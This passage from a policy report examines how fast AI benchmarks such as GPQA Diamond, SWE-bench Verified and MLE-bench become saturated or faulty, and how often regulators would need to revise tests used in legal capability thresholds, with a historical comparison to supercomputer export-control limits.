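| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | By September 2026 | At most 34 | Vals AI, saturated |
| Cybench | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 | Anthropic, saturated |
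| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 | OpenAI, contaminated and faulty |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | February 2026 | 8 | Anthropic, saturated in its broad sense of the word |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 | OpenAI, faulty |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | Still in use | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Still in use | – | – |

The seven tests that failed lasted a median of 18 months. The four published since August 2024 lasted between eight and 18 months, far less than the two from 2021. Selection explains part of this difference, because a test from 2025 can count as a failure here only if it failed quickly. In the 60-benchmark study by Akhtar and colleagues, most tests less than two years old were not yet saturated.

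A test may also have stopped distinguishing the best models well before anyone said so. By April 23, 2026, the five best scores in There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* list, which collects developers' own results, lay between 93.6 and 94.4 percent. The test has 198 questions, so two scores in this range would have to differ by about 4.7 points for an ordinary significance test to separate them. Vals AI's final ranking includes Grok 4.6, which came out on August 12, so Vals AI was still running the test at least three and a half months after the April scores. Developers' own scores are reasonable evidence because Epoch AI found that most of those it checked closely matched its own runs of GPQA.

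Faults can go unnoticed for longer. The tasks that OpenAI found unfair in SWE-bench Verified had been unfair since the benchmark's release. A law that used it from the first day would have relied on a faulty test for all 18 months.

### The pace of progress

Tests need revising sooner when models improve faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only about 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated similar rates of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

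The equation behind the index gives a rough idea of what this pace means for a single test. Suppose a test is informative as long as the best model scores between 10 and 90 percent. The increase in capability that takes a model from one end of this range to the other is:

Range = 2 × ln(9) / α, or about 4.39 / α

ARC-AGI has a slope (α) of 0.21, so its range is about 21 points. At the current pace of 14 points a year, the best model crosses that range in 18 months. At 6 points a year, it would have taken three and a half years. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and a range of 55 points, so it would last almost four years at the current pace, but it measures small differences in capability less precisely.

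These figures assume that the test is very hard when it is released. If the best model already scores 40 percent on a test with a slope of 0.21, the test has less than 11 months left.

Progress also comes in jumps. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's trend line predicted about 168 for that week, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Its score was at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction range for the next record, about 164 to 174.

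The index is too imprecise to time a revision to the month. Lee reported 166 points for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Bogaart and colleagues reported 169 after Epoch AI changed its statistical method. Three points amount to about two and a half months of progress. A higher score also doesn't guarantee equal progress at practical work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the index's top two models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

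### The JRC basket in late 2026

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended that a regulator update their basket of six tests every six months by removing saturated tests, adding new ones, adjusting the thresholds and revising the testing instructions. A new test should be widely accepted, which the regulator could judge by whether it has more than 100 citations or developers use it to compare their models. It should cover general capabilities or skills that the other tests miss, and it should cost no more than about $1,000 to run. If developers have to test their own models, the test should also be public.

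By December 2026, when the basket is about a year and a half old, few of its tests can still rank the leading models.

| Test | Best known results | Saturated under the JRC rule? | Still suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.3 percent in early 2025 | Not then | Unclear without newer scores |
| GPQA-diamond | 95.45, 95.20 and 94.70 percent in September 2026 | Not unless the regulator lowers the ceiling | Not for ranking leading models |
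| MATH-level-5 | 95.2 percent in early 2025 | Not then | Probably not |
| HumanEval | 97.0 percent in early 2025, later 100 | Probably | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 percent in early 2026 | Not then | No, because of contamination and faults |
| MLE-bench lite | 90.91 percent | No | Yes, with reservations |

HumanEval is the clearest case for removal. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100 percent on it and could recite nearly all the tasks with their solutions. Top scores on MATH-level-5 are probably near the maximum too, since OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.2 percent in early 2025 and the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by more than 30 points since then. That progress also makes the MMLU-Pro scores from early 2025 too old to rely on.

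GPQA-diamond would formally stay in the basket, because the best score is 4.55 points short of 100 percent. But first and third place are only 0.75 points apart, or about one and a half questions. If the regulator found that nine of the 198 questions had wrong answers in the key, the ceiling would fall to 95.45 percent and the test would count as saturated. The JRC rule also depends on the three most capable models, and Vals AI's ranking is archived, so it will not include new ones. A regulator that wanted to keep checking the test would have to run it itself or require developers to do so.

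The case for keeping MLE-bench is the strongest. When it came out, the best system won at least a bronze medal in 16.9 percent of its 75 competitions, according to *MLE-Bench*. On the "lite" selection that the JRC study recommends, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* raised the record from 39.6 to 47.7 percent. The record listed in Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* is now 90.91 percent, equivalent to a medal in 20 of the selection's 22 competitions.

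That result comes from a system that combines four models from three companies, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. The score is also imprecise, with a standard error of about six points, because the test has only 22 competitions. The benchmark's *MLE-bench* page recommends repeating each evaluation at least three times because results vary so much between runs. Each attempt can take 24 hours, so testing one model three times on all 22 competitions could take almost 1,600 machine-hours.

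### How much of the time a test would be out of date

A simple model shows how these lifetimes interact with slow procedures. Suppose a test works for L months, the regulator needs D months to notice that it has failed, and replacing it takes another R months. The whole cycle lasts L + D + R months, and the test is out of date for D + R of them:

Share of time out of date = (D + R) / (L + D + R)

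With L = 18, D = 3 and R = 12, the share is 15/33, or 45 percent. If replacement takes three months instead of 12, the share falls to 25 percent. These numbers are illustrative, although 18 months is the median in the table of lifetimes.

The formula makes slow procedures look better than they are, because it assumes that every new test has a full 18 useful months in force. If officials choose the test at the start of a 12-month procedure, it has only six useful months left when it takes effect. The share then becomes (D + R) / (L + D), or 71 percent. If the procedure takes 18 months or more, the test has already failed by the time it takes effect.

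The next table uses the durations of the different legal routes, with L = 18 and D = 3 throughout.

| Route | R in months | Out of date, if the test is new when it takes effect | Out of date, if officials choose it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test under SB 53 | 0, as there is no waiting period | 14% | 14% |
| Executive Order 14409, first version | 2 | 22% | 24% |
| Massachusetts proposal, next evaluation | Up to 4 | Up to 28% | Up to 33% |
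| EU delegated act, objection period only | 3 to 6 | 25 to 33% | 29 to 43% |
| EU code of practice, time to write it | About 10 | 42% | 62% |
| US notice-and-comment rulemaking | 6 to 36, as an example | 33 to 68% | 43 to 100% |
| EU compute threshold, from the drafters' call to the earliest possible change | At least 20 | At least 56% | 100% |
| Harmonised standard EN 18286 | 41 | 71% | 100% |

The shares measure only speed, and a developer that replaces its own test immediately may choose an easier one. The figures for delegated acts also leave out the time the Commission needs to draft and consult. The EU's compute threshold, though not a test, shows how long the Commission can take to start.

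### Calendars, triggers and reserve tests

A regulator can shorten the time a test is out of date by noticing failures sooner or by replacing tests faster. Reviewing tests on a fixed schedule helps it notice failures sooner. If tests fail at random times, a regulator that reviews them every six months will notice a failure after three months on average, and one that reviews them yearly will notice after six. If replacing a test then takes three months, the test would be out of date 33 percent of the time with yearly reviews and 25 percent of the time with six-monthly reviews.

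Fixed update dates help developers plan, but a test can become unreliable between them. Suppose the EU had adopted the JRC basket in July 2025, with updates due in January and July 2026. The regulator would probably have kept SWE-bench Verified in January, read OpenAI's audit in February and then waited until July to remove the test. If it had been free to act immediately, it could have switched to SWE-bench Pro in February, as OpenAI recommended, but it would have needed another test in July, when OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Waiting keeps a test with known problems in use, but it gives researchers time to find faults in the replacement.

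Frequent replacement also adds to the error from linking tests. If the test were replaced every six months, and each link had a standard error of 2 points on Epoch AI's scale, the combined error after ten years would be about 9 points, or almost eight months of progress. With five replacements, it would be 4.5 points. The JRC proposal limits this problem because it replaces only saturated tests.

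Under a triggered system, the regulator starts a revision when measurements show that a test is becoming less useful. This avoids replacing a test that still works, but somebody has to keep testing new models. A saturation trigger would also miss other failures. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best score was about 81 percent, far below the JRC rule's limit.

Audits could be a second trigger for reviewing a test. Epoch AI recently started Benchmark Reviews, a programme that audits the quality of AI benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A law could require the regulator to review a test within, say, 30 days of a serious finding by an outside auditor. The regulator would still decide whether to remove the test.

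The regulator could also start revising a test before it fails, using the trend in scores as a forecast. For example, on a test with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.21, the best model should score 90 percent once it reaches 170.5 on Epoch AI's index. The trend line reaches that level in mid-January 2027, so a regulator relying on this forecast could have begun a three-month procedure in mid-October 2026. But Fable 5.2 passed that level on November 9, so the new test would still have come about two months late.

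Preparing a replacement test in advance protects better against such surprises. If a finished test is waiting and approval takes one month, a three-month delay in noticing the failure leaves an outdated test in law 18 percent of the time. If the regulator notices within a month, the share falls to 10 percent. The replacement needs its own checks for faults, and the regulator should run the reference models on it while those models are still available.

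Reserve tests also age, because models continue to improve while the tests are held back. If a test for the leading models would last 18 months and the regulator holds it back for a year, only six months remain. A reserve test for a relative threshold therefore has to be harder than a test of current models needs to be, or the regulator has to add harder questions regularly. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers plan for this from the start, with rules for when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark.

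The three approaches can support one another. A yearly review date gives developers a timetable and makes the regulator look at the test even if nobody has complained. Triggers prompt a revision when a test fails between those dates, and a reserve test gives the regulator a replacement to adopt. Yearly reviews alone would be enough only if tests could be replaced very quickly or lasted much longer than recent ones have.

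### What revisions cost

Testing the most advanced models is becoming expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens in nine sets of tests and cost an average of $26.54 per task. At that price, the JRC's selection of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified would cost about $1,300, above the recommended $1,000 limit. At $40 per million output tokens, the output for all nine sets would cost $11,000 for one model, or $55,000 for five.

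A regulator could afford this several times a year. The larger costs are probably staff to run and check the tests, the legal procedure, and developers' work retesting their models. Using fewer questions would save money but make the test less precise.

Stewart reports an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47 percent every quarter, or roughly 13-fold in a year. If it costs $1,000 to test a model that just reaches a legal threshold today, testing an equally capable model next year might cost about $80. A regulator that has to keep testing the most advanced models benefits less, since newer models may use more tokens and cost more per token.

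### Fewer revisions with a fixed level

Fixed thresholds should need fewer revisions than relative ones because saturation harms them much less. If a test for a fixed threshold lasts 48 months, it would be out of date 24 percent of the time, even with three months to notice a failure and a 12-month replacement procedure. That is slightly less than for an 18-month test with a three-month procedure.

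This is a good reason to prefer a fixed level where the law's purpose allows it, especially if only a slow procedure is available. But 48 months is an assumption. Contamination, faulty questions and new testing methods still limit how long the test stays useful. OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified after 18 months would have applied to a fixed threshold too.

A fixed threshold may also stop singling out unusual models long before the test fails. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record on Epoch AI's index with 130 points. The last model in Epoch AI's list to score lower came out in March 2025, so a threshold of 130 would have covered every later model, including small and cheap ones. That would be the correct result if 130 marked a real danger, but a legislature that wanted to regulate only a few leading developers would have had to raise the threshold within a year.

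The US export controls on supercomputers went through many such increases. Exporters needed a licence for machines above a limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which depended on the destination. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, the limit was:

- 7,000 MTOPS in 1996
- 12,300 in 1999
- 28,000 in 2000
- 85,000 in 2001
- 190,000 in 2002

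The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, as ordinary commercial computers kept catching up with it. Congress at first required 180 days' notice before some of these changes, a large part of the time between doublings, but cut the period to 60 days in 2000.

Higher limits could not fix the measure itself, because buyers learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that was as powerful as a controlled supercomputer, even though each machine stayed below the limit. In 2006, after more than a decade of using MTOPS, the government replaced it with a measure based on floating-point operations, weighted by the type of processor.
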